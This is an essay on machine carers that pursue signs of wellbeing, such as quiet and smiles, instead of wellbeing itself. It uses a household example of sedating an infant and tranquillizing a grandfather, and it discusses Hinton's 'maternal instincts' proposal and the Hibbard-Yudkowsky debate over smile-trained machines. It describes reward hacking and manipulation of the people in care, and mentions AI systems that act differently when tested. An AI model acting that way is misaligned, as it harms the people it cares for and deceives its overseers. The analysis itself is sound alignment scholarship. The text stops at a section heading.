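# Machine carers that pursue signs of wellbeing instead of wellbeing

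## How a machine could be built to care, and where signals come in

A machine carer is a robot or computer program that looks after someone who needs care, such as an infant, a patient or an elderly person. Its purpose is that person's wellbeing, meaning how well their life is going for them. Engineers have no way to feed wellbeing directly into a computer, so they connect a camera, a microphone and a button for rating the service, and the machine learns its work from smiles, quiet and statements of contentment. It may find ways to produce these signals that leave the person no better off, or worse off. If those ways are easier, it will tend to prefer them.

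The example throughout is a household where a machine looks after a five-month-old girl and her grandfather. The girl has started to cry, and her grandfather is anxious and keeps asking whether the front door is locked. The machine can look for the cause. The girl may be hungry or cold, or have an ear infection. Her grandfather may have an overactive thyroid, which can cause anxiety, or he may be worried about an unpaid bill, or have had nobody to talk to since his wife died. The machine can also distract them, with a rattle for her and a television quiz for him. Or it can sedate them, by giving her a medicine that causes drowsiness and putting a tranquillizer in his tea.

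Each of these is sometimes right. An overtired baby needs rocking more than she needs a diagnosis, a man waiting for a biopsy result may be glad of a game of cards, and doctors prescribe tranquillizers for good reasons. So we can't tell a good carer from a bad one by its choice alone. We also need to know why it made that choice, and in particular whether it would still have chosen the tranquillizer if the unpaid bill had been in plain view.

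That depends on what the machine is built to increase. In machine learning, *reward* is a number that the system computes after it acts, and training adjusts the system so that actions followed by high numbers become more frequent. Animals have a rough counterpart in brain activity that strengthens whatever behaviour came just before it. A *caregiving drive* is a built-in source of reward that makes an animal or a machine look after others. The crudest caregiving drive for this household would give the machine a point for every minute in which the girl does not cry and the grandfather does not ask about the door. Crying and asking are *signals*, which are observable things that a carer takes as evidence of how someone is.

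Engineers would have to reward the machine for signals of wellbeing, because no carer has ever been able to observe wellbeing directly. A mother who hears crying infers hunger from the hour, the pitch of the cry and what worked yesterday. Silence is just as ambiguous, since a silent infant may be content, asleep, exhausted or seriously ill. A blood test or a brain scan would improve the evidence, but the carer would still have to infer wellbeing from it. Philosophers disagree about what wellbeing consists in, but on many of their accounts it depends partly on things that no instrument could register at the time, such as whether an infant will learn to settle herself, or whether a grandfather will still be seeing his friends in the spring. The grandfather can say how he is, but he may say that he is fine because he does not want to be a nuisance. He may also be sincerely mistaken, as a man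 with an overactive thyroid is when he attributes all his symptoms to worry.

### Three faults

Suppose the girl does have an infected ear. The infection hurts, the pain makes her cry, the microphone picks up the crying, the program classifies the sound, and the rule withholds the points. A carer can go wrong at several places along this chain, and the faults are worth distinguishing because their remedies are so different.

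The machine may misread the signal, for example by mistaking a cry of pain for a cry of hunger and warming a bottle. New parents often make this kind of mistake, and engineers know how to reduce it with better microphones, more recordings or a thermometer.

The machine may read the signal correctly and then try to change the signal instead of helping the girl. It correctly classifies the cry as pain, but gives her the sedative because that ends the crying sooner. As an invented example, suppose the machine tries to maximize quiet minutes over the next hour. Finding the infection, reaching a doctor and giving the right medicine takes forty minutes of crying and works nine times in ten, for an expected 18 quiet minutes (0.9 × 20). The sedative takes ten minutes and works nineteen times in twenty, for an expected 47.5 (0.95 × 50). The machine therefore sedates her, and a perfect microphone would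 not change this, because the machine has not misheard her. Counting over a week instead of an hour helps somewhat, since an untreated infection will wake her again, but it does not help enough. A healthy infant also wakes, gets hungry and cries, and a steadily sedated one does so much less, so a healthy child can never get the highest score under this rule.

Finally, the machine may tamper with its own reward. Without drugging the girl or caring for her, it could unplug the microphone or, if it can edit its own program, rewrite the rule to award a point every minute whatever happens.

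We are concerned with machines that act on the signal by altering the person, unlike tampering machines, which alter themselves. AI researchers use the word *wireheading* for producing reward or pleasure directly instead of through the events that normally cause it. They usually have in mind a machine that does this to itself, but the household machine does it to the people in its charge. Goodhart's law, a principle from economics, describes the general pattern in which a measure that tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once somebody optimizes the measure. Quiet in a house, for example, tracks comfort well enough when nobody is trying to maximize quiet. Bill Hibbard's early proposal to train machines on human smiles had the same problem.

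A more intelligent machine misreads signals less often, if at all, but the problem of pursuing the signal instead of wellbeing may well get worse, since the machine can find more ways to stop a baby crying. This complicates the best-known recent proposal for building caring machines, which concerns machines much more intelligent than we are.

### Hinton's mothers and LeCun's guardrails

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, made the proposal on 12 August 2025 at Ai4, an industry conference in Las Vegas. According to Egan's CNN article *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*, Hinton argued that any intelligent AI agent will soon acquire the subgoals of staying alive and getting more control. He said companies' plans to keep such agents submissive will fail because the agents will find ways round the restrictions.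 The only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one was "a mother being controlled by her baby", so he argued that developers should give AI "maternal instincts". He added that he did not know how to do this technically.

He has since returned to the idea many times, with varying confidence. In a December 2025 interview, reported in TMTPost's *Maternal Instincts are Key to AI's Co-existence With Humans* (2025), he predicted that "we will figure out how to build AI with very strong maternal instincts", but admitted that he had held the view for only a few months and had not read all the literature. On 26 February 2026, Senator Katherine Hay asked him at a Canadian Senate committee how a government might foster or legislate for such instincts, and whether it was possible at all. He replied, "We don't even know if it is possible", according to the Senate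 of Canada's *Evidence* (2026). He contrasted the problem with climate change, where people know the remedy, and guessed that one AI researcher in a hundred was working on the existential threat. On 30 April he told an audience in Toronto that the proposal was "the best I can do here, so far", according to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*.

One of Hinton's slides in Toronto described the aim more exactly than the word "maternal" does. It said the AI should want people "to be happy and to realize their full but rather limited potential." He had made a similar point in December, when he observed that mothers of disabled children still want them to do the best they can. These two aims can diverge. A grandfather on a steady dose of tranquillizer might report that he is happy while realizing very little of his potential. Hinton has not said how a machine should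 weigh the two aims, or what it should look at to judge whether people are realizing their potential, which does not show on a face.

The proposal was still current in October 2026, when Hinton told The Telegraph that humanity would be "toast" unless people made AI systems that care about them. IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast' Unless Robots Are Taught* (2026) fairly pointed out that the approach remains theoretical, with no demonstrated method.

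Much of the criticism is about the word "maternal". Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, described the plan in Fortune as giving AI the qualities of traditional femininity. Boran (2026), in *AI’s ‘maternal instinct’ reveals a narrow view of gender roles*, objects to that framing because it assumes that care is feminine and that self-sacrifice comes naturally to women. Harrison Dupré, in *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, doubts that there is a ready-made instinct to copy, since many mothers feel no immediate bond with their infants and learn it over time. The anthropologist Sarah Hrdy takes a middle position. She told National Geographic (2018) that hormones in pregnancy prime a mother to respond to her infant, and that after the birth she responds to the infant's cues step by step. Hrdy and her husband also tested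 their own saliva after meeting their grandson. His reading rose 26 per cent at first and 63 per cent some days later, by which time it matched hers. Two people are too few for a study, but the result is consistent with a drive that adults of either sex have and that cues from the baby bring out. "Caregiving drive" is the better term for that, and it is enough for Hinton's argument.

Boran also reports an objection from the philosopher Paul Thagard that human care depends on chemistry and physiology that computers lack, so a machine could at best simulate caring, and a simulation guarantees nothing once the incentives change. Thagard may be right, but human physiology doesn't guarantee care either. A tired father can still reach for a sedative. Whether its carer is a person or a machine, the household needs to know what the carer will do when sedation is the easier option.

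Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, replied to Hinton on LinkedIn. He called the proposal a simplified version of his own, which he names "objective-driven AI": engineers hard-wire the system so that it can act only to complete objectives that people give it, subject to guardrails. TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts* quotes the post and names the two guardrails he thinks essential, submission to humans and empathy. Below these he wants many simple rules. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* gives two of his examples, that a robot should not run people over and that it should not swing its arm about near people, especially while holding a kitchen knife. All this would be the machine's equivalent of instinct. (He did not make it up for the occasion. Futurism had earlier reported tweets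 in which he said that AI assistants would have hard-wired drives.)

Hinton and LeCun agree less than LeCun's reply implies, because Hinton thinks submission will fail and LeCun makes it a foundation. For the household, though, the difference between LeCun's low-level rules and his two main guardrails, empathy and submission, matters more. A robot can check that it is following the rule about the knife, because its sensors detect where its arm is and who is near. It cannot check empathy that way, because it has to estimate how the girl feels from her signals alone. Submission does little for her either, as she cannot give an order. Her grandfather can, and if he says "make me stop worrying", the robot could obey him by using the tranquillizer. The engineers could add a rule against sedatives, and they probably should, but the robot would then turn to the next easiest way to get quiet, which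 might be leaving the television on all the time.

### Control by crying

Hinton's comparison rests on the claim that the baby controls the mother. The baby does this by crying and, after some weeks, also by smiling, since she cannot give instructions, pay wages or leave. At the Starmus science festival in Tenerife on 20 October 2026, Hinton said that a baby's crying can determine what its mother does because her instinct pushes her to attend to it, according to ABC Color's Spanish-language report *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026). In the model he recommends, then, the weaker party exercises control through signals, and the extent of its control depends on them.

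LeCun noted in his reply that parental drives extend to other species, so people protect and feed helpless or cute animals they might otherwise eat. A commenter on *Should we align AI with maternal instinct*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, offered the housecat as the nearest thing to a weak creature that has reliably won over a far more intelligent one, largely by co-opting maternal instinct. The remark is half a joke, but it fairly illustrates that the drive evidently responds to certain looks and sounds, not only to the interests of one's own child.

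In the December interview, Hinton listed what evolution had built into the mother. According to TMTPost, he said that she cannot bear the sound of crying, that there are hormonal effects, that she "gets lots of rewards for being nice to the baby", and that she "genuinely cares". An engineer who used this list as a specification could build several different machines. A machine that cannot bear crying has a reason to feed the baby, an equally good reason to sedate her, and some reason to switch off its own microphone. A machine rewarded for acts of niceness has a reason to perform them whether or not the baby needs them. Everybody wants the machine that genuinely cares, but the list doesn't describe a mechanism that would make it care.

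A carer controlled by signals can also control them. At Ai4, Hinton warned that future AI systems might manage people as easily as an adult bribes a three-year-old with candy. The candy stops the tantrum, so the adult now controls a signal that was supposed to control the adult. A machine far more intelligent than the people in its care would have far more of these tricks than human parents do, and its attachment to people's smiles would give it a motive to use them.

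Hinton has a reply to the worry that a machine might rewrite its own drive to care. He says most mothers would refuse to turn off their maternal instincts, because they know it would be bad for the baby. At Starmus he added that a mother may long for sleep while her child cries and still not want to lose the instinct that gets her out of bed. The reply is reasonable, but it gives no protection against acting on the signal, because it assumes that the drive already aims at the baby's good. A machine whose drive aims at quiet would have just as much reason to keep that drive, since a future self indifferent to quiet would bring about less of it. The argument shows that a machine may keep whatever drive it has, which makes it more important to get the drive right at the start.

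His plan for handling failures has a similar gap. He suggests that other AI mothers might restrain a "rogue mother" who wanted to harm the baby. That might work, but the machine that sedates the girl does not want to harm her, and other machines built to the same design would find nothing wrong in a silent nursery. Human inspectors could have trouble too. At Starmus, Hinton described a "Volkswagen effect", named after the carmaker that cheated on its emissions tests, in which an AI system that detects it is being tested may behave differently in order to pass.

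Still, critics have not answered one argument for the comparison with mothers. Crying greatly distresses human parents, and they have had the means to drug infants for centuries, but although some have done so, most do not. Parents who wanted only quiet would behave differently. The open questions are what keeps mammalian care from ending in sedation, and whether anyone can specify it exactly enough to build it into a machine.

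## What philosophers say a carer should aim at

Suppose the machine has been putting the tranquillizer in the grandfather's tea for a year. He no longer asks about the door. The bill is still unpaid and his friends have stopped calling, but he sincerely says he is content. Most people would say the machine has failed him. An engineer who wants to build a better machine needs to know why, so that she can work out what it should aim at instead.

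The tea can't be wrong only because it sedated him. Suppose his wife had died of cancer, and in her last week, when no treatment relieved her pain, she accepted her doctors' offer to keep her asleep until she died. This is palliative sedation, which doctors use for dying patients when nothing else controls their pain, breathlessness or delirium, and it can be good care. In both cases, a camera in the bedroom would have recorded a quiet person with a relaxed face. An account of what a carer should aim at ought to rule out the tea and allow the wife's sedation, preferably for reasons that somebody could build into a machine.

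### Pleasure, real and faked

Hedonism is the view that wellbeing consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. In the simplest version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* attributes to Jeremy Bentham, the value of a pleasure depends on how long it lasts and how intense it is. Hedonism easily explains why sleep was better for the wife than agony, since it ended her pain even though it gave her no pleasure. It also gives a reason to object to the tea. Calm is not the same as pleasure, and a drug that dulls a man's worry may also dull his enjoyment of his card games and his granddaughter. If he would have enjoyed life more with the bill paid and his friends back, then by this standard the machine gave him the worse life.

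However, that objection depends on how the sums come out. Kraut (2024) discusses a creature he calls McTaggart's oyster, which feels no pain and only the mildest pleasure. If pleasures simply add up, an oyster that lives long enough will have more wellbeing than the best human life of normal length. If a superb human year is worth 1,000 units and an oyster year is worth 1, the oyster overtakes an eighty-year human life after 80,000 years. Some people accept this, but many say they would choose the human life over an oyster's life of any length. A machine caring for a grandfather could do the same arithmetic over a decade. If his ordinary life mixes joy with a good deal of grief, ten years of faint, unbroken ease may have the higher total.

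John Stuart Mill tried to avoid this result by claiming that some pleasures are better in quality than others, so that no amount of a lower pleasure equals the pleasure of reading Shakespeare. Critics have long replied that if nobility makes one pleasure better than another, something besides pleasantness must be valuable.

The best-known argument against hedonism is a thought experiment in Robert Nozick's *The Experience Machine* (1974). Neuropsychologists can stimulate your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while in fact you float in a tank with electrodes attached. You may choose a lifetime of such experiences in advance. Nozick thought plugging in would be a mistake, because people want to do certain things, not only to have the experience of doing them. Someone might refuse only because other people need her, so *The philosophy of wellbeing* (Happier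 Lives Institute, 2025) suggests imagining that you are the last person alive and have no duties to anyone. According to the *Lecture Supplement on Robert Nozick's "The Experience Machine"*, Nozick also imagined a machine that would turn you into any sort of person you wished to be, and another that would also produce the right results in the world. He thought we would refuse those too, because we want to live our own lives in contact with reality.

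The grandfather is worse off than the customer in Nozick's experience machine, because nobody asked him and he got only mild calm, while the customer chose his experiences and got splendid ones.

The experiment is famous, but it is unclear how much it proves. *What we learn from the experience machine* (2011) compares the passage to a Rorschach test, because different readers find different arguments in it. Hedonists can also explain our aversion to the tank. People who pursue pleasure directly tend to get less of it than people who lose themselves in books or games, so a person who believes that novels and friendships matter for their own sake will probably enjoy life more. Hedonists can therefore recommend the same belief that makes us recoil from the tank. This weakens the experiment as evidence against hedonism, but it does not give us a reason to think hedonism is true.

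*Wirehead Hedonism versus paradise engineering*, an undated essay in favour of abolishing suffering by biotechnology, makes a bolder reply, blaming our distaste on two misleading pictures. One is the drugged citizens of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, and the other is the laboratory rat that presses a lever to stimulate its own brain until it dies. The essay argues that engineered wellbeing could leave people curious, clever and affectionate, with some days better than others but all of them good. It quotes the Dalai Lama as saying that he would be the first patient for a riskless electrode that removed negative emotions "without impairing intelligence and the critical mind". The essay's forecasts go far beyond present science, but its philosophical point does not depend on them. A hedonist has no reason to call a pleasure counterfeit because of its cause if someone really feels it and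 it lasts.

On any view, a smile without pleasure is a false sign of wellbeing. If a sedative stops a girl from crying while her ear still hurts, a hedonist will object as strongly as anyone. Hedonism therefore forbids a machine to fake the signs of pleasure, but it allows the machine to wirehead the people in its care, and may even require it, as long as the pleasure is real.

### Wants that a carer can change

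Desire theories hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that he gets what he wants, whether or not he feels anything when he gets it. They explain what is wrong with life in Nozick's tank, since the man inside wanted to write a novel and has not written one. Economists adopted these theories because choices reveal preferences, while pleasure is hard to measure, and an engineer might like them for the same reason.

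A carer can also satisfy someone by changing what he wants. The simplest desire theory counts only present desires, and the tranquillized grandfather has very few. He wants his chair, his television and his tea, and he has them. Adding up fulfilled desires over a whole life does not solve the problem, as Derek Parfit showed with an imaginary drug. It costs nothing, never runs out and gives no pleasure, but it creates a strong desire for itself every morning. On this theory, becoming addicted would improve your life every day, because each dose fulfills a strong desire. A machine that pursued the highest total could raise it by making people want whatever it could most easily supply.

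One repair gives priority to people's desires about how their lives go as a whole. A year ago, the grandfather would surely have preferred not to spend his old age drugged. But even these desires depend on what people happen to know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an orphan raised in a monastery who can stay as a monk or leave to become a cook or a gardener. He stays because he has no conception of the other lives, although he might have been better off outside.

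The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum have described a similar problem on a much larger scale. People who live with lasting poverty or subordination often come to want only what they think they can get, and may then say they are satisfied. Philosophers call these wants *adaptive preferences*. Sen and Nussbaum argue that we should judge how people are doing partly by what they are able to do and be, because their satisfaction may reflect how little they have learned to expect. The grandfather adapted in a similar way when, after some months without visitors, he stopped expecting any and then stopped minding.

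A desire theorist can answer that the desires that count are those a person would have if he were fully informed. But on a strict desire theory, a person benefits only when he gets something he actually wants. If a grandfather doesn't want his friends back, but would if he were informed, their visit does him no good. A theorist who says that it does him good anyway has given up the desire theory and is only using informed desires to find out what is good for people. The machine would also have to guess what the grandfather would want if he were informed, and nobody could check the guess by asking him.

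Desire theories give little guidance about the girl, who at five months wants to eat and be held but has no wishes about her life as a whole. Some philosophers think that children need a different theory of wellbeing from adults. Desire theories are easier to apply to the wife, who wanted the sedation. If she had wanted to stay awake for two more days until her son arrived, a desire theory would have counted that wish as a reason to wait, whereas a hedonist would have weighed only the pleasure of the visit against the pain.

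### Goods on a list

According to an objective list theory, some things are good for a person even when they are neither pleasant nor wanted. The list often includes knowledge and friendship, and some philosophers add autonomy, which means living by one's own informed judgement. On this view, the tea is clearly bad for the grandfather. He has lost his friends, he does not know the state of his own affairs, and the machine is running his life without his knowledge. If the machine keeps the girl drowsy, she loses the hours in which she would have learned to grasp and babble.

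People often complain that such lists are elitist. John Rawls imagined a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. A list theorist would want her to return to mathematics. Others think that if she is really informed and not ill, counting grass is the best life for her. A hybrid theory tries to satisfy both sides: the goods on the list benefit a person only when she also enjoys or wants them. Of all these targets, the hybrid would be the hardest to fake, because the machine would have to ensure both that a man had a real friendship and that he was glad of it.

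The machine would still need some way to tell whether he had a friend. Engineers would probably count visits, and the machine would learn to increase visits. The goods on a list also need weights. A machine following a list of only knowledge, friendship and autonomy might have kept the wife awake in agony for the sake of conversation, so the list must also include relief from pain and give it more weight as the other goods become unattainable.

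Most of these theories imply the same verdict on the tea as described. They differ on a better drug that would give the grandfather lasting, clear-headed joy while the bill stayed unpaid and the friends stayed away. No such drug exists, so the dispute matters little for a machine that can only sedate, though it would matter a great deal for one that could invent new drugs.

### Wanting something for someone's sake

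In *Welfare and Rational Care*, Stephen Darwall (2002) holds that what is good for a person is what one ought to want for him insofar as one cares for him. This can differ from what the person wants for himself. A depressed man may prefer to stay in bed even though he admits that an evening with friends would be better for him. He may see no reason to go because he thinks he is not worth caring for, but someone who cares for him does see a reason.

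Darwall also distinguishes caring for someone from merely wanting him to do well. Mill explained how people can come to want wealth for its own sake, because they have long associated it with the things it buys. Darwall points out that someone could come to want another person's wellbeing in the same way, without caring about the person. A machine rewarded for high wellbeing scores would be in much the same position, even if the scores were accurate.

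To show what kind of concept wellbeing is, Darwall describes a novelist who happily believes that his book has sold 10,000 copies, when it has sold 12. Two friends can agree on every fact about the novelist and still disagree about whether the belief is good for him. Darwall thinks they must be disagreeing about what to want for the novelist's sake. If he is right, better instruments alone could not settle how the grandfather is doing, since two people who had all the readings could still disagree.

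Darwall's definition looks circular as an instruction to an engineer. The machine should aim at what a caring person ought to want, and a caring person is presumably someone who wants what is good for others. Darwall agrees that he cannot define care in terms of wellbeing, but he replies that he doesn't need to define it, because care is "a natural psychological kind", a mechanism in normal human beings that he calls sympathetic concern. We can refer to it without a definition, as people referred to water before they knew its chemistry. He adds that we say a woman wants what is good for her friend because she cares for him, never that she cares for him because she wants what is good for him.

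A critic can still raise a dilemma for the theory. If wanting someone to do well is part of what caring for them means, the theory is again circular. If it is not, a person could care deeply for someone without wanting them to do well at all, which sounds absurd. Rosati calls the theory rich and appealing but denies that it amounts to an analysis of welfare.

Even if Darwall's reply succeeds as philosophy, it helps people more than machines. People already have sympathetic concern, so they can use the definition by asking themselves what they would want for the grandfather, but a machine has no such concern to draw on. If care is a natural kind, scientists may find out how it works and engineers may copy it, but the definition does not specify what to copy. A perfect copy would still not be enough, because Darwall's definition concerns what a carer *ought* to want, which can differ from what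 a caring person does want. A loving daughter, for example, may want her father sedated because she can't bear to see him anxious.

Darwall also thinks a carer should want the best life for someone, which he says consists of activities in which a person appreciates things of real worth, such as music or the children he is raising. The experience and the real worth may each contribute something alone, but he thinks they contribute far more together. He can therefore grant that the man in Nozick's tank gets something, though much less than a real novelist, and that the grandfather in his chair gets less than either. People who loved the wife could want her sedation for her sake, so the definition allows it, but they would have reached that conclusion without the definition.

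### Care for what a person can do

In *Caregiving in Philosophy, Biology & Political Economy* (2023), the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik argues that a carer does more than add the other person's goals to her own. She recognizes that his goals differ from hers and may conflict with them, and she still helps him get what he needs to pursue them. A parent has to help a child who cannot make his own decisions become someone who can. (The paediatrician Donald Winnicott thought that a good mother gradually does less for her infant.) Likewise, a therapist helps a patient form desires that may be very different from the therapist's own.

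Helping a person reach his own goals is different from serving either his good or his wishes. Gopnik, Levi and Ugolnik (2025), in their *Introduction* to a collection of essays on caregiving, consider an elderly father who insists on eating badly or on staying in a house that is no longer safe. His daughter might aim at what is objectively best for him and move him out, or at what he thinks is best and leave him there. Or she might try to give him the means to reach his goals himself, probably by fitting a handrail.

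The political scientist Slaughter (2023) objects that Gopnik never defines care. That is a serious gap for an engineer. Gopnik describes a "delicate and difficult balance" between responsibility for someone's welfare and respect for their autonomy, but she does not say how to find it. Researchers have since tried to measure how much a person's actions can affect what happens next, and such a measure might fill part of the gap.

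Brian Christian, who writes about computer science, argues in *Computational Frameworks for Human Care* (2025) that a carer must accept people as they are and also empower them. He illustrates both requirements with science fiction. In E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909), a vast Machine feeds and doctors people who live alone in small rooms. Its care would not suit a strong child, so it has every infant who promises to be strong killed, on the ground that an athlete could never be happy there. In Ray Bradbury's "The Veldt" (1950), an automatic house ties the children's shoes and paints their pictures, and the son no longer wants to do anything except look, listen and smell. Christian concludes that true care must empower people to care for one another and, eventually, to stop needing care.

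The point about caring for one another applies to the household, where the grandfather could rock the baby. A machine that always reaches her first and rocks her better takes away one of the few useful things he can still do, even if it never touches his tea.

In *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026), the philosopher Scot Rousse starts from the computer scientist Stuart Russell's warning about "human enfeeblement", in which people hand over so much work to machines that they forget how to run their own civilization. Rousse thinks people could lose something more basic, the capacity to care about anything. He treats this capacity as a set of skills that need practice: letting oneself be struck by something that matters, putting a vague concern into words, committing oneself without guarantees, and coordinating with other people through requests and promises.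 Present AI systems mostly give people what they ask for, and Rousse wants designers to build systems that support these skills instead.

Rousse's account fits the grandfather unusually well. The grandfather may have kept asking about the door because he felt that something was wrong and could not say what. With help he might have got from asking about the door to thinking about the bill, and then to making a telephone call. The tranquillizer removed the feeling that could have prompted him to do this. Rousse's paper is conceptual, though, and offers no measurements showing that AI has weakened anyone's capacity to care. Rousse also says that caring in his sense is morally neutral, since drug cartels care about their work too. A machine that strengthened these skills would need further guidance about what people used them for.

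Palliative sedation shows the limit of all these accounts, because it takes away every ability a person has. A machine that aimed only at what people can do would have kept the wife awake as long as she could still form a sentence. Christian notices the difficulty when he mentions hospice care, which cannot lead to independence. He says it keeps something of the same spirit, because the carer still prepares the person for an experience of her own, in this case death. That is a humane view of hospice work, but it stretches the meaning of "empowerment" a long way. It seems better to say that a carer should aim to relieve suffering as well as to make people more capable, and that relieving suffering may sometimes matter more.

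### When a carer says no

A carer who does whatever people ask is not always caring for them. Christian considers machines that infer a person's goals from his behaviour and then help him reach them. Such a machine would help a compulsive gambler gamble. Gopnik, in *A Very Human Answer to One of AI’s Deepest Dilemmas*, gives a similar example from her own life. She would rather write her column than scroll through bad news, but she finds the scrolling hard to resist. If people are in conflict with themselves, a machine meant to help them has to decide which side to help.

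Christian offers four grounds on which a carer might refuse a request, without choosing among them.

- The carer may simply have wishes of her own. A parent's wish that her child should not be electrocuted overrides the child's wish to push a fork into a socket. For a machine this ground is far too broad, since a machine built to want quiet has wishes of its own as well.
- The person's future self may be grateful for the refusal, as an adult may be glad that his parents limited his sweets. But a machine can also manufacture gratitude. After a year of tea the grandfather might sincerely thank it. This ground gives no help with the wife either, who had no later self to consult.
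- The person may have higher purposes that conflict with the present request. This is attractive for the gambler who wishes he could stop, because the refusal then rests on something he himself wants. The machine still has to find out which purposes are the higher ones, and it should not take its own convenience as a clue.
- The carer may appeal to what is objectively good for the person. That requires an objective list, and it brings back the disagreement about what belongs on it.

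All of these grounds are open to the charge of paternalism. In reply to Gopnik, Teles (2023) says in *Egalitarian Pluralism* that a politics of care must settle who has the authority to decide what care consists of. The same has to be settled for a machine carer. If the grandfather says he is content, an engineer needs a good reason to build a machine that acts as if he were wrong.

A theory of wellbeing can imply that the grandfather is doing badly without implying that anyone may force him to do better. Darwall explains why by distinguishing care, which is concern for a person's good, from respect, which is concern for his standing to run his own life. When a toddler refuses broccoli, his refusal matters to his parents only as evidence of how unpleasant eating it would be for him. Once he is a competent adult, his will counts in its own right, and parents who still consider only his good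 are being paternalistic. The machine that looks after both a baby and a grandfather would therefore need to treat their refusals differently, and to change how it treats the baby's as she grows up.

By this standard the tea was the paternalistic act, because the machine never asked. The case is harder if the grandfather asks for the tranquillizer. The machine could tell him about the unpaid bill and suggest that a doctor test his thyroid. If he still wanted the drug, respect would favour leaving the decision to him and the doctor. It would not require the machine to supply the tablets itself, since declining to supply them is milder than preventing him from getting them.

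Respect for competent adults leaves a loophole that an engineer would have to close. A tranquillizer can make a man less competent, so a machine could sedate the grandfather first and then, with some justification, treat his wishes as it treats the baby's. His consent counts only if he gives it before the drug. The wife's doctors asked her while she was still able to refuse, and only after other treatments had failed. A machine could fairly easily follow a rule about asking first, but judging whether other treatments had really failed would be much harder, especially if its reward rose whenever the patient went quiet.

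## From smile-trained machines to a numerical model of the failure

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed giving machines a mother's love 24 years before Hinton recommended maternal instincts. His plan started an argument about smiles that people now mostly remember as a joke about smiley faces. The original texts contain a better objection than the famous one, and it applies directly to a machine with a sedative.

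In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) rejected Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics because laws are ambiguous and a clever enough machine would look for loopholes. He wanted to give machines emotions instead. Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the result into much more intelligent machines as innate values, so that human happiness would reinforce whatever those machines had just done.

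Besides smiles, Hibbard wanted the machines to predict future happiness and to value measures such as health and wealth. He warned against reducing everything to one number such as average happiness, since a machine could raise the average by letting unhappy people die. He wrote that a mother values each child and puts her energy where it is needed. Some of this would help in the household, where a measure of health might catch the girl's ear infection. But the machine would still rely on what it measures or predicts about people, and Hibbard did not explain what would stop it from manipulating the measurements instead of improving people's wellbeing.

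Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, objected to Hibbard's machine on a mailing list on 29 May 2003. He wrote that "euphoride", evidently an imaginary drug that causes euphoria, would satisfy the machine, and so would quintillions of tiny mannequins. The machine would appear to work until it was strong enough to replace people with mannequins.

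Only the mannequins would require the machine to misread what it saw. People on euphoride really would be smiling, and they might feel wonderful.

Hibbard (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, answered the next morning that an intelligent mind predicts the long-term effects of its actions. Its model of the world would connect happiness with family, friends, freedom and a vocation, and unhappiness with loneliness and drug addiction. He noted that babies first love their mothers for touch, warmth and milk, and come to love them in a much richer way. He himself valued the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, but it never occurred to him to drug her or to replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

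Hibbard's reply is right about shortcuts that soon fail. But a model of the world only predicts what will happen. If a drug produced happy voices for forty years, an accurate model would predict forty years of happy voices, and a machine rewarded for happy voices would choose the drug. Hibbard has no use for the tape recording because he loves his wife and listens to her voice to know whether she is happy. Something in human development leads from wanting milk to this kind of love, and Steven Byrnes tries to explain it with his theory of the brain's social drives. Hibbard assumed that any intelligent machine would develop it too.

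Hibbard also pointed out that Yudkowsky's argument counts against any values defined by what a machine can observe. He thought the argument therefore proved too much, because a learning machine has to learn from something. But the argument's wide reach may only show how hard the problem is.

### A face and a picture of a face

In 2006 Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter that quoted the 2001 plan. He asked whether a neural network trained on smiling faces would count a tiny picture of a smiley face as a smile, and whether a powerful machine containing such a network would tile the galaxy with these pictures. In *Re: Two draft papers* (2006), Hibbard objected that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, it would recognize human expressions better than we do. His *Reply to AIRisk* (2006) accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by describing a machine that was intelligent enough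 to control the galaxy but couldn't tell a smiley from a human face.

In *Re: Two draft papers*, Yudkowsky (2006) agreed that a superintelligence could tell them apart. Any computer can, since two different photographs are different strings of ones and zeros. But detecting a difference does not determine which of them to count as a smile.

There are 16 possible black-and-white images of four pixels, and 65,536 ways to sort them into smiles and non-smiles. If a teacher labels ten of the images, the other six can still be sorted in 64 ways, all consistent with those labels. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky uses images of 256 by 256 pixels. There are 2 to the power 65,536 of these, so a teacher could label only a tiny fraction of them. The learner classifies the rest according to its built-in bias, and a faster computer with the same bias would classify them the same way. Yudkowsky illustrates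 this with a story, which he says may not be true, about an army neural network that was supposed to detect camouflaged tanks but had learned to detect cloudy days.

This argument shows that nothing guarantees the sorting we want, but a real machine might still get it right, and Hibbard's optimism about that looks more reasonable than it did in 2006. *alignment is proven tractable* (2026), a post on LessWrong, claims that people can now convey to a computer what their words mean and what they actually prefer, which they could not do ten years ago. The title goes too far, but a current chat system will probably answer sensibly if asked whether a drugged baby is a happy baby.

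A sensible answer does not fix the 2001 plan, however, because the plan rewards the machine for happy expressions. A machine that knew how smiles differ from happiness would still get its reward from smiles, and the knowledge would help it produce them with less effort.

Yudkowsky makes the decisive point at the end of *Magical Categories*. Even if Hibbard taught a machine exactly which expressions count as smiles, it would behave well only while it was too weak to get smiles except by pleasing its programmers. Once it was powerful, it could wire people's faces into permanent smiles. Hibbard's complaint about dim superintelligences does not apply, because this machine knows what a smile is. Nor does the machine need to be superintelligent, since a household machine that could open the medicine cabinet could use drugs to produce the signs of wellbeing it was trained to seek.

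### Long-term satisfaction

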